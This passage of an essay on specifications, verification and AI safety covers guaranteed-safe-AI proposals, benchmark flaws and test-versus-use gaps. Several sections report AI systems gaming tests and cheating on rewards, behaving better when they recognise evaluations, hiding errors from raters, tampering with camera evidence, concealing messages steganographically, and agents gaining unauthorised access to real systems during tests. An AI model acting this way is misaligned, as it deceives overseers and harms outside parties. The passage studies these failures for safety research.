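A few weeks later, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues went further in *AlphaProof Code* (2026) by proving properties that users would recognise. They worked on the library that encrypts messages in the messaging app Signal, and on its unmodified machine code. One property is that someone who steals a user's keys today cannot use them to read earlier messages. Another is that a conversation can become private again after such a theft.

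Google DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof for this result, and a computer checked them. The result also depends on about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and define "secure", and a person has to judge whether those are right. That person reads about one line for every 250 lines of proof, which is far less than reading everything. But 26,000 lines is still a long document, and checking the proof would not reveal a mistake in those lines.

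People who use Signal want only the intended readers to see their messages. That depends on the app, but also on the phone being free of spyware and the sender choosing the right recipients. In March 2025 the US national security adviser accidentally added a journalist to a Signal group in which officials discussed air strikes on Yemen. The app delivered the messages securely to everyone in the group, including the journalist.

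Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the specification and choosing the model and its assumptions. Their company sells verification services, so they have an interest in making this argument, but the Signal figures support it. They discuss an engineer at Anthropic who asked an AI model to formalise a piece of software and got 16 bug fixes from a few short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it does not yet establish whether the code is correct, since a checked proof applies only to its own model and specification.

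### A proposal to write the world down

Some researchers want to use proofs to control the effects of AI systems, including effects far outside the computer. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable;
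- a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI system meets the safety specification, relative to the world model.

In the terms used for the turnstile, the world model is W. The "safety specification" is a requirement, R, because it concerns effects in the world and not only signals at the interface. The verifier must show that W and the AI system together guarantee R. The proof therefore still concerns a model, as Smith pointed out, but the proposal calls for writing that model down where others can examine it.

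A small invented case shows how this could work. A neural network, a program that learned its behaviour from examples and that nobody fully understands, drives a cart along the aisles of a warehouse. The requirement is that the cart has stopped before it touches anyone in front of it. The world model consists of five limits:

- The cart never goes faster than 2 m/s.
- Its brakes begin to work within 0.2 seconds of a command.
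- They then slow it by at least 2 m/s every second.
- Nobody walks towards it faster than 2 m/s.
- Its sensor detects anyone ahead and measures the distance to within 0.1 m.

The engineers add a simple checking program that can overrule the network and apply the brakes. They need to know how far away a person must be when it brakes. At 2 m/s, the cart covers 0.4 m in the 0.2 seconds before the brakes work. It then takes 1 second to stop and covers another 1 m. In those 1.2 seconds, a person can walk 2.4 m towards it. The total is 0.4 + 1 + 2.4 = 3.8 m, and the sensor may be wrong by 0.1 m. If the checker brakes whenever the measured distance falls to 3.9 m, the cart will always stop in time.

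The argument holds for any neural network, however badly it drives, because the checker can override it. It also doesn't require an accurate simulation of brakes or people, only limits that reality does not exceed. Proponents call a model built on such limits conservative.

Suppose someone spills oil and the brakes slow the cart by only 1 m/s every second. The checker still brakes at 3.9 m, as it should, and the cart hits the person at about 1.2 m/s. The proof was correct, but it assumed a dry floor. The engineers could have assumed the weaker braking, but the checker would have to brake at 6.9 m, and in a busy aisle the cart would hardly move. Alternatively, the cart could measure its own braking and slow down on a slippery floor, but this would work only if it found the oil before it met a person.

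No braking figure helps if a worker steps out from behind a shelf 1 m in front of the cart. The model assumes that the sensor detects anyone ahead, which is false when a shelf hides them. A verifier cannot find this error because it takes the world model as given. If two of the limits contradicted each other, the verifier would approve any design.

### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson argued against the larger hopes for this approach in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He mainly criticized *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and an earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, which discussed proofs that DNA synthesizers could not produce dangerous pathogens and that drones could not cause harm. Dickson observed that nobody has such a proof for any physical system now in use, and that these proofs would be so valuable that someone would have produced one if it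 were practical.

Dickson's example of what engineers do achieve is the software that helped to land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. JPL used a verification tool to show that the code was free of certain internal faults, but nobody proved anything about the landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions to software, so even perfect verification would leave about 80% of the risk. The Mars Polar Lander suggests that this estimate overstates what verification can do. The probable cause of its loss counts as a software failure, but a proof that the code met its software specification might not have prevented the loss, because the specification lacked the crucial clause.

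Dickson then asks what a proof about DNA would require. He argues that predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would mean simulating the virus and a human body over years. In 2022 researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. A team at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain would take over a million petabytes.

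In a reply published with Dickson's essay, a reader objects that he attacks a stronger proposal than anyone made. The proposal was to check narrower questions, such as whether a DNA machine is making something harmful. The reader quotes examples including a machine that cannot make certain listed pathogens and AI chips that work only in a permitted place. Dickson himself quotes Dalrymple and colleagues as aiming to keep the risk below "a conservatively specified bound", which does not obviously require simulating every cell.

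A machine can check a sequence against a list without a model of the body. But the goal is to keep anyone from making a dangerous virus. A proof that the machine refuses every sequence on the list ensures this only if the list is complete and nobody can get the same material another way. Biologists would have to judge those assumptions, and keep judging them as the science advanced.

Conservative limits work best where harm depends on a few things that engineers can measure, as with the cart. Dickson's example at the other extreme is a chatbot that must not mislead people. A true statement or a genuine photograph can mislead when somebody presents it out of context, and the chatbot's designers don't know who will read an answer or where it will end up. They would probably struggle to write a limit that is both true and useful.

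A narrow task also makes a machine less useful. Jackson notes that engineers design every device for a restricted setting, and that a pendulum clock won't keep time on a ship. But early clocks also ran fast in winter and slow in summer, and people needed them all year, so clockmakers had to invent a pendulum that compensated for temperature. Warehouse managers with a cart that stops whenever anyone comes within 7 m will be under similar pressure to change the cart or ignore its limits.

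Dickson's last objection is that a customer can check a proof by computer, but cannot easily check that a physical machine is the one the proof describes, with the same circuits and no hidden changes. A customer using a chatbot over the internet has no machine to inspect. Dickson concludes that any guarantee about a real machine would need continuing physical inspection. Proponents could accept this, as safety engineers in other industries do, but it means that a guarantee can expire.

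Hatfield-Dodds (2024) shared some of these doubts in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said that he liked formal verification and wanted a range of approaches to AI safety, but that many papers substantially over-claimed. By contrast, the speaker in the talk *Provably Safe AI* proposed making it illegal to build AI with general human-level abilities without quantitative safety bounds, and compared this to the rules for selling medicines. The talk's evidence was a neural network that had learned to add. Researchers extracted its method as ordinary code and proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly. This is a real achievement because it turns an opaque program into one that people can check. But addition needs no domain assumptions, so the example leaves out the part of the problem that Dickson thinks is hardest.

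The disagreement is partly about what counts as a guarantee. Dickson is right that nobody can prove outright that a drone will never hurt anyone. But the arguments for the turnstile and the cart are proofs about physical outcomes, provided their assumptions hold. Such a proof is useful because it shows which assumptions the owner should check, but a regulator who hears "guaranteed" may not ask what the guarantee depends on.

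### The position in 2026

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but thought that major help with the approach as a whole would come only with superintelligence, if at all. AI now helps with proofs on a scale that few people expected in 2024. It has also begun to help with work beyond the proofs. Claude turned existing tests into formal statements, and an agent guided by people wrote the specifications for Signal.

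The models in those projects describe processors, an operating system and people who attack a network. Cryptographers have used a conservative model of such attackers for decades. They typically assume that attackers can read, block and alter every message, and that the only thing attackers cannot do is break the underlying mathematics, so there is no need to predict what attackers will do. This works because an attacker on the network can affect the software only through the messages it receives. A person in a warehouse can affect a cart in many other ways, such as by leaving a pallet across its path.

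Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple set up to develop the approach. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams working on the mathematics of world models, on verification and on how institutions might use the results, and the programme is still open to funding applications. Its researchers can now count on getting proofs with little effort, which they could not do when the programme began. They still have to show that people can write a world model for a physical task that is accurate enough to rely on and loose enough for the machine to remain useful.

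## Where tests of AI systems and the intended results come apart

The proposals for guaranteed safe AI require a written world model and safety specification, but most AI developers write neither. A company that wants a model to recognise pedestrians or repair software usually starts with a rough goal, many examples and a way to score the results. A training algorithm then adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the model until the score is high. Nobody works backwards from the requirement through a list of domain assumptions, as Jackson and Zave did for the turnstile.

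### What replaces the specification

Suppose a company trains a coding agent, a model that edits a software project's files on its own. The requirement is that the people who run the project get working changes that they can maintain. The company has training data, a reward signal (the number that training is meant to increase) and test scores instead of a specification. Each is useful only if some assumption connects it to the requirement.

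| Stand-in | For the coding agent | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Code that people have published | Published code resembles the code that the project needs |
| Reward signal | Points for a change that passes the project's tests | A change that passes the tests solves the problem |
| Test score | The share of benchmark problems that the agent passes | The agent will do about as well on the project's own problems |

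These assumptions may be true of code that people write but not of code that training produces. The rate at which a damper wears doesn't depend on the turnstile's software. But a training algorithm tries many behaviours and strengthens those that score well, so it may find one that earns a high reward without giving the wanted result, even if no human programmer would have thought of it.

Christian Kästner, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Machine Learning is Requirements Engineering* (2020) that a trained model is more like a specification than a program. A bug is normally a departure from a specification, but when a model mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, there is no written specification for it to depart from. The model itself specifies an output for every possible image, and the software that runs it nearly always computes that output correctly.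 Verification in the usual sense is therefore easy and uninformative. The hard part is validation, which means checking whether the rule the model learned suits the world. On this view, developers who collect training data do the work of a requirements engineer who interviews people, and they can make the same mistakes, such as leaving out everyone who uses a wheelchair.

Kästner's comparison explains why a high test score should not reassure anyone the way a proof would. It fits less well in one respect, because people can read a specification. An engineer who saw 760 ms in the turnstile's table could ask where the number came from, but nobody can find the assumption that pedestrians walk upright by reading through a model's billion parameters.

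Requirements engineers have tried to adapt their methods to machine learning. Vogelsang and Borg (2019), in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, interviewed four data scientists about how they find, specify and check requirements, and concluded that training models instead of writing code changes the requirements engineer's job too. *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* proposes describing hard-to-specify concepts such as "pedestrian" explicitly, much as Jackson wanted a designation for every basic term, and using the descriptions to look for gaps in the training data. In 2026, *From Failure to Alignment* found that the field still lacked a systematic process for reasoning about the requirements of learned systems.

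### A hand in front of a ball

Two early experiments show what a false assumption looks like in a learned system. The systems were tiny compared with current models, but the experiments are simple enough that the mistake is easy to see.

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. In their method, a person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that looked closer to the goal. A program learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward. In one task, the researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand instead learned to move between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball.

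The requirement was that the hand hold the ball, but the rater saw only a flat picture. The researchers assumed that if the hand looked as if it was holding the ball, it was. That is usually true when someone is trying to pick something up, but it failed here because the training rewarded the hand for the appearance. The researchers responded by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge, which gave the rater better information without changing the goal.

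### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to run and jump past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles well but often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

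In the terms used for the turnstile:

- R: the agent collects the coin.
- S, as the agent learned it: run to the right-hand end and avoid the obstacles.
- W: the coin is at the right-hand end.

W and S together guarantee R, and W was true on every training level, though nobody chose to rely on it. The agents would have scored very well on any number of new levels with the coin in its usual place, just as the horizontal bias would have stayed in range on any number of Ariane 4 flights.

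Unlike the robot hand's reward, the reward in CoinRun was correct, since an agent earned it only by reaching the coin. The fault was in the training levels, where "go to the coin" and "go to the end" always led to the same place. When the researchers moved the coin in even a small share of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often. But they could make that change only because they had considered that the coin's position might vary.

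*Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) cites the same problem in medicine, where models intended to detect Covid-19 instead distinguished adults from children. This can happen if the chest scans of infected patients come from adults and the comparison scans come from children. A model can then separate the two groups by estimating age, and it would also score well on further scans from the same hospitals.

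### Code that passes and code that people can use

Coding offers the best current evidence of how far test scores can diverge from the results people want. A software test checks code at its interface, by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. Maintainers want more than passing tests, because they will have to read, extend and repair the code for years.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The agent passed the developers' tests, which it could not see, in 38% of its attempts.

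METR's staff then read 15 attempts, one per task, and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but one of these did not do its main job correctly, three had poor or missing documentation, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to make a passing attempt usable, a third of the time the whole task had taken a developer. Four passing attempts are a very small sample, and the reviewers did not themselves work on the projects.

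A larger comparison by METR (2026) addressed both weaknesses. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real Python projects, each with tests that a proposed change must pass. METR paid four maintainers, people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 changes written by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a change.

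Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR treated that figure as the best achievable result and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a 34% acceptance rate became a score of 50%. This adjustment reduced the average gap between the test scores and the maintainers' lower scores from 35 to 24 percentage points, but maintainers would still have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

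The reasons for rejection changed from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that did not solve the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would earlier have failed the tests were rejected only for poor style or readability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on style and readability, which the tests did not measure. METR found weak evidence that the maintainers' scores were rising more slowly than the test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year. When it counted only the best model at each date, the difference fell to 4.1 points and was not statistically significant.

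The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a change after a maintainer's comments. METR therefore does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the comparison dates from September 2025, so the 24-point difference describes an earlier generation of models. More recent evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group, which studied 7,524 changes that people merged into OpenAI's public Codex project between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's merged work would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models estimated these times, which measure the amount of work rather than its quality. But someone at the project decided to merge each change, which a test score cannot show.

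### Tests that reject correct code

A test can also reject a code change that does everything its users wanted. OpenAI released the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems to remove the unfair ones, and stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

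In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the task had not specified. One task was to make a diagram tool take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the description, so an agent that solved the problem with a differently named function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality the task had not described. The tests for one of these problems came from a change that had fixed three separate issues, but the task described only one.

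The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it had picked because a strong model struggled with them. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. METR had found far fewer wrong rejections. Its maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 problems and would have accepted a change for only one of them. The two results are compatible because OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests could reject a good solution, while METR's maintainers judged particular changes, many of which may have had other faults.

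The audit also exposed a false assumption that the problems were new to the models. A benchmark score is supposed to show that a model can solve new problems, but these problems and their solutions had been public for years. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one of them included a parameter that the tests required but the task did not, along with the software version that had introduced it.

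OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, human reviewers judged 249 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks (34.1%) to be broken. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the main fault was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The other broken tasks had tests that were too strict or instructions that were incomplete or misleading.

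The best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and every task with weak tests would have reached only about 75%. If the reviewers were right, the leading model must have passed some tasks whose instructions did not properly explain what the tests required. It may have guessed well or remembered the answers, but it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

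OpenAI used AI agents to help with this second audit, and notes that such flaws are now much easier to find. An agent can run the tests and read the surrounding code for hundreds of tasks. People who decide to check a benchmark's assumptions can examine every one of them this way with little effort.

### High scores without the work

A model may also pass a test in a way the test's designers did not intend, as the robot hand did. Researchers often call this reward hacking or cheating. In METR's 2025 comparison, the agent several times found the human developer's solution online, and METR excluded those attempts.

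By some measures, cheating has become much rarer. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about its Claude Mythos Preview model, gives cheating rates for tasks in which a model operates a computer through its screen. When the instructions warned against cheating, Mythos Preview cheated in 3.8% of cases, compared with 20.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.6% for Claude Opus 4.6.

A blogger's experiment suggests some caution about such figures. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that deliberately included an opportunity to cheat. The model cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. peralice at first wondered whether Anthropic had solved the problem and suspected that the few recorded cases were grader errors. On closer inspection, the numbers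 in the model's descriptions of its solutions differed from those in its code in ways that mattered.

peralice then chose one task on which the model often cheated, and added a line to the instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. On a task from a public benchmark that had a flaw nobody had planted, Fable 5.2 exploited the flaw. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days. But it raises the possibility that part of the improvement comes from models recognising traps, which would do nothing for a user whose tests are faulty by accident.

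### Whether tests predict behaviour in use

Developers who test a model before release assume that it will behave in use roughly as it did in the tests. This is a domain assumption, and it can be false if the model can distinguish testing from use and behaves differently in each.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tasks it takes to be real, never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and suspects a test in 96% of test cases. Of 1,000 test cases, about 40 would seem real to it, and it would misbehave in about four of those. Testers would report a rate of 0.4%, but users, whose tasks all seem real to the model, would see a rate of 10%. Running ten times as many tests would make the testers' estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 10%.

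The 96% figure is a real measurement by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models for the government. Nobody has shown that the model it tested behaves like the one in the example. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic's figure for the earlier Mythos Preview was about 29% of transcripts, as reported in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The tests differed, so the two figures do not measure a trend. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American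 ones within a few months.

Counts of how often a model mentions that it may be in a test are hard to interpret, because a model may mention the possibility without believing it, or believe it without saying so. Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5's awareness of being evaluated was significant and "not always verbalized", so a count based on what the model writes would be too low.

One remedy is to make the tests more realistic. AISI built a tool that imitates the working environment of a coding agent inside an AI company. Models much less often considered that they might be in a test there than in the standard version of the software the tool was based on. This work may need repeating for every new model, because a later one could detect details that an earlier one missed.

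The most direct evidence comes from comparing tests with real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) did this at OpenAI for six models in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, using long tasks in which an agent encounters a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests than in comparable situations in real use, although one might expect agents to behave better when tested.

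Hsu and Arnesen think the models' beliefs about what the tests were for may explain the gap. For instance, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might continue despite a warning that it would heed in ordinary work. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose. Telling the agents only that they were being evaluated did not change the results significantly. Telling them the correct purpose raised their scores substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered their scores.

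This seems to conflict with peralice's result, in which a single line about a benchmark made Fable 5.2 cheat far less. But that line also described the benchmark as a measure of behaviour, which strongly hints at its purpose. Both results would make sense if models respond more to what they think a test measures than to being tested. Either way, a test score partly reflects the model's guess about the test, and that guess will be absent when people use the model for real work.

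A gap between test results and real behaviour matters even when the tests make a model look worse than it is, because developers may hold back a safe model or train away behaviour that does not exist outside the tests. Tests that made six models look worse than they are could also make a seventh look better. OpenAI has started to track the difference directly, which is close to Leveson's advice to monitor an assumption itself instead of waiting for harm. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology goes further and argues that testing before release should no longer be the centre of efforts to control AI. It wants more weight on gradual release and live monitoring, although these can reveal some failures only after users have encountered them.

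### Tests that reached the real world

Testers also assume that the test environment is sealed off. If it is, a model can do no harm there, so they can give the model tasks that would be dangerous anywhere else. This assumption proved false several times in 2026.

Anthropic used an outside partner's tests to measure how well its models could break into computers. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test machines to the internet. According to Anthropic, neither company knew about the connection until additional monitoring exposed it in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic found three of them in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts. It later searched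 about 481 million and found no others as serious.

A wiring mistake on the Mars Polar Lander cut a test off from the real sensors, whereas the mistake here connected a test to real targets. In both cases the people running the test had a false belief about the equipment that nobody had checked beforehand. But Anthropic also passed its false belief on to the model being tested, so if the model accepted its instructions, it would have thought it was attacking a practice target. That makes it harder to judge from these cases what the model would do to a target it knew to be real.

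AISI intentionally gave agents internet access during a test of their hacking abilities because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that some agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI had relied on the agents to use the connection only as intended. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened its control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. By October it could resume most of its work.

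Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less serious cases, some from tests and some from the company's everyday use of Claude. The model submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions on access to data. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

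*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders, but it makes the tests less like ordinary use, in which Claude often works on the live web. An agent that finds only a copy of the web, or no web at all, may have one more reason to suspect that it is being tested.

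## Whether designer intent for AI can be checked at the interface

Each of the misleading tests in the last section relied on a particular false belief, such as the belief that maintainers would accept any code change that passes the tests. Developers can correct such beliefs one at a time. It is a separate question whether any test of inputs and outputs, however good, could show by itself that an AI system does what its designers want.

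Designer intent is whatever the people who build an AI system want it to bring about or respect, whether or not they have written it down. An interface-level check is any test or proof whose result depends only on the machine's inputs and outputs. Examples include running a project's software tests and proving that a program meets its specification for every possible input.

### The argument in four steps

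1. An interface-level check gives the same verdict in any two situations where the machine receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs.
2. Some pairs of situations have the same inputs and outputs but differ in a hidden fact about the world.
3. Designer intent often mentions such a fact, so the designers get what they want in one situation and not in the other.
4. In those cases no interface-level check can establish by itself that the designers have what they want. They also need a domain assumption that rules out the bad situation.

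The first step is true by definition and the fourth follows from the other three, so any disagreement must be about the second or third.

As before, let h stand for the hidden facts, v for the inputs and s for the outputs. An interface-level check can separate success from failure in every case only if this condition holds:

For all h, h′, v and s: if W allows both (h, v, s) and (h′, v, s), then R is true in both or false in both.

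The inputs and outputs determine whether R is met once the domain assumptions in W have ruled out some situations. Without any assumptions, W allows every situation, and they can't determine this if R depends on a fact hidden from the interface.

Designers can often settle for a check that sometimes fails a good result, as long as it never passes a bad one. The turnstile's specification is strict in this way, because it forbids an unpaid push even though the person pushing is not yet inside. But even a strict check needs W to rule out the bad situations behind every record it passes.

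### A diamond that only looks safe

The best-known example for AI comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), by Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and moving parts, and the owner watches through a camera. One trained model predicts what the camera will show if the system takes a given sequence of actions. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system carries out a plan whose predicted video that model rates as good. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people have to judge them by the predicted video.

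| What happens overnight | What the camera shows | Is the diamond safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond on its pedestal | Yes |
| A thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake | The same | No |
| The system's own actions make the camera show an old picture | The same | No |

If the thief gets past every sensor, the vault receives the same readings and sends the same commands as on a quiet night, so a check of the complete record must give the same result for both nights. To trust the picture, the owner needs a reason from outside the record to think that the swap did not happen. Perhaps nobody can make a convincing fake, or guards search everyone who leaves the building. Both are domain assumptions, which the owner can investigate by asking jewellers or watching the guards.

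The argument does not depend on how likely a swap is. If good fakes are very rare, the picture is strong evidence that the diamond is there, and most owners would reasonably rely on it. But they would also be relying on good fakes being rare.

Tampering with the camera differs slightly, because the record of outputs includes the commands that did it. Someone who knew what every command does to the camera could find them, but that knowledge is part of W, and nobody has it in this example.

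### Facts hidden from the people who check

Sometimes the interface contains the missing fact, but the people who judge the machine do not see it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse an AI assistant that installs software by typing commands and is rated by people who see only a log. The assistant can add an instruction that discards error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. If the raters seldom suspect this, training on their ratings teaches the assistant to hide its errors.

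The added instruction is one of the assistant's outputs, so raters who read the commands could find it. A more thorough check at the interface solves this problem, but it would not help with the swapped diamond, because there is nothing more to read.

Reading all of a system's output may not be enough in practice. Taylor et al. (2016) describe a system that draws pictures of cats and hides encrypted messages in the least significant digits of the image data, which would look random even without a message. An inspector without the key has no effective way to tell which pictures contain messages, even if the inspector is more intelligent than the system.

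Tests can also fail to show which machine the testers have, even if the testers know everything about the world. Two AI models may behave identically in every test and differently elsewhere. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that when a model can detect signs of a test, good behaviour in a finite set of tests shows only that it belongs to a group of models that would all have passed. To illustrate this, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to comply when prompts openly signalled an evaluation. The model behaved differently when prompts signalled an evaluation less directly.

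A proof covering every input would remove this ambiguity, if anyone could produce one for a large AI model. It would not help with the swapped diamond, because the vault behaves the same way on both nights.

Tests are still useful despite both results. Santos-Grueiro says that they can find failures and show how a model behaves under the conditions tested. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derived bounds on what an agent could do in a new environment, given its past behaviour. The bounds assume that the agent uses a model of the world to guide its behaviour, which the behaviour alone does not establish.

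### Goals about the world

The third step depends on what designers want. Taylor et al. call aims that concern the world rather than the system's sensors "environmental goals", such as making sure that someone gets lunch. To train a system to put food in a room, developers might install a camera and a scale and ask a person to press a button on seeing food. The system would then learn from a picture, a weight and a button press, not from the food itself.

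In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system receives its reward as a numerical input, so anything that produces the right input counts as success. A utility function, in Taylor et al.'s sense, instead assigns a value to each state of the world as the system's own model represents it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives an early example in which utility depends on a variable the agent cannot observe directly.

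Taylor et al. sketch how developers could define such a function for the sandwich. They put a real sandwich in the room and record the state, G, that the system's model assigns to the world at that moment. A function φ then summarises each state S as a short list of numbers, and the system prefers states whose summaries are close to that of G:

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖

The difficulty is choosing a φ that gives real and apparent sandwiches different summaries. One idea is to choose a φ that predicts future observations well. Taylor et al. test this idea on three states.

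| State | The sensors now | After the system moves the camera | Sandwich? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a real sandwich | Sandwich | Sandwich | Yes |
| B: a printed picture, with a rock on the scale | Sandwich | A sheet of paper | No |
| C: the system has replaced its sensor data with a simulation | Sandwich | Sandwich | No |

State B looks like A only until someone moves the camera, so a φ that predicts future observations would probably distinguish them. It would not distinguish C from A, because the simulation can supply the right picture whatever the system does next. For C, Taylor et al. suggest using the system's past. Just before it entered the simulation, the system could still have looked at the empty table. If φ can change only gradually, its summary of C must be close to its summary of that earlier state, and therefore far from its summary of A. They present this as a direction for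 research and do not claim that it works.

Taylor et al. acknowledge that it is unclear why a system would build a whole simulation to avoid making a sandwich. They think a system is more likely to do this when the real task is very hard.

A utility function of this kind would direct the system towards the sandwich instead of the picture. The developers would still have to check whether the states that the system's model represents as "sandwich" are the ones that contain a sandwich. If they looked only at the system's inputs and outputs, they would again be unable to tell A from C.

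### Formats, stop signals and honesty

Some of what designers want can be checked entirely at the interface. For example, a company may want every reply from a model to be in JSON, a text format that other programs can read. A short program can check each reply, and no hidden fact can change the result. The third step of the argument is therefore false for this requirement, and the check does not depend on W.

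An interface-level check can settle whether an agent sends any commands after it receives a stop signal. But people usually press a stop button because something is going wrong in the world, and the check can't settle whether the agent's earlier commands are still causing harm. For example, a warehouse cart may keep rolling after its last command, and a program that the agent started on another company's computer may keep running.

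Rules of conduct seem to avoid the problem of hidden facts about outcomes, because an adviser can be honest by reporting what he or she believes, without knowing how things will turn out. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an answer as truthful if it is correct, and as honest if it is the one the speaker considers most probable. Suppose an AI system sees the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and someone asks it whether the sun is shining. If it gives the answer it considers most probable, it is honest even if that answer is wrong.

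A system that knows little can therefore still be honest. But checking its honesty requires comparing its answers with its beliefs, which are inside the machine and which developers may not know how to read. Designers usually also want users not to form false beliefs. Users' beliefs are hidden facts about the world, and users can form false ones from statements that are all true.

Developers could reward true answers instead and hope that honesty follows. Friedl and colleagues show that this goal makes sense in suitable environments, because a capable enough agent with enough information always guesses correctly, so its honest answers are the true ones. But somebody has to judge which answers are true. In their example, an agent learns from an engineer's labels to say whether pieces of code are correct. Even if every label in training is right, the agent could fit them equally well by reporting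 whether the code is correct or by reporting what the engineer would say. These two rules differ only when the code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

If the judge makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, it can be proved that every agent that performs as well as possible will give the judge's answers instead of honest ones. It can also be proved that training may produce an agent that imitates the judge even if the judge would make mistakes only outside training.

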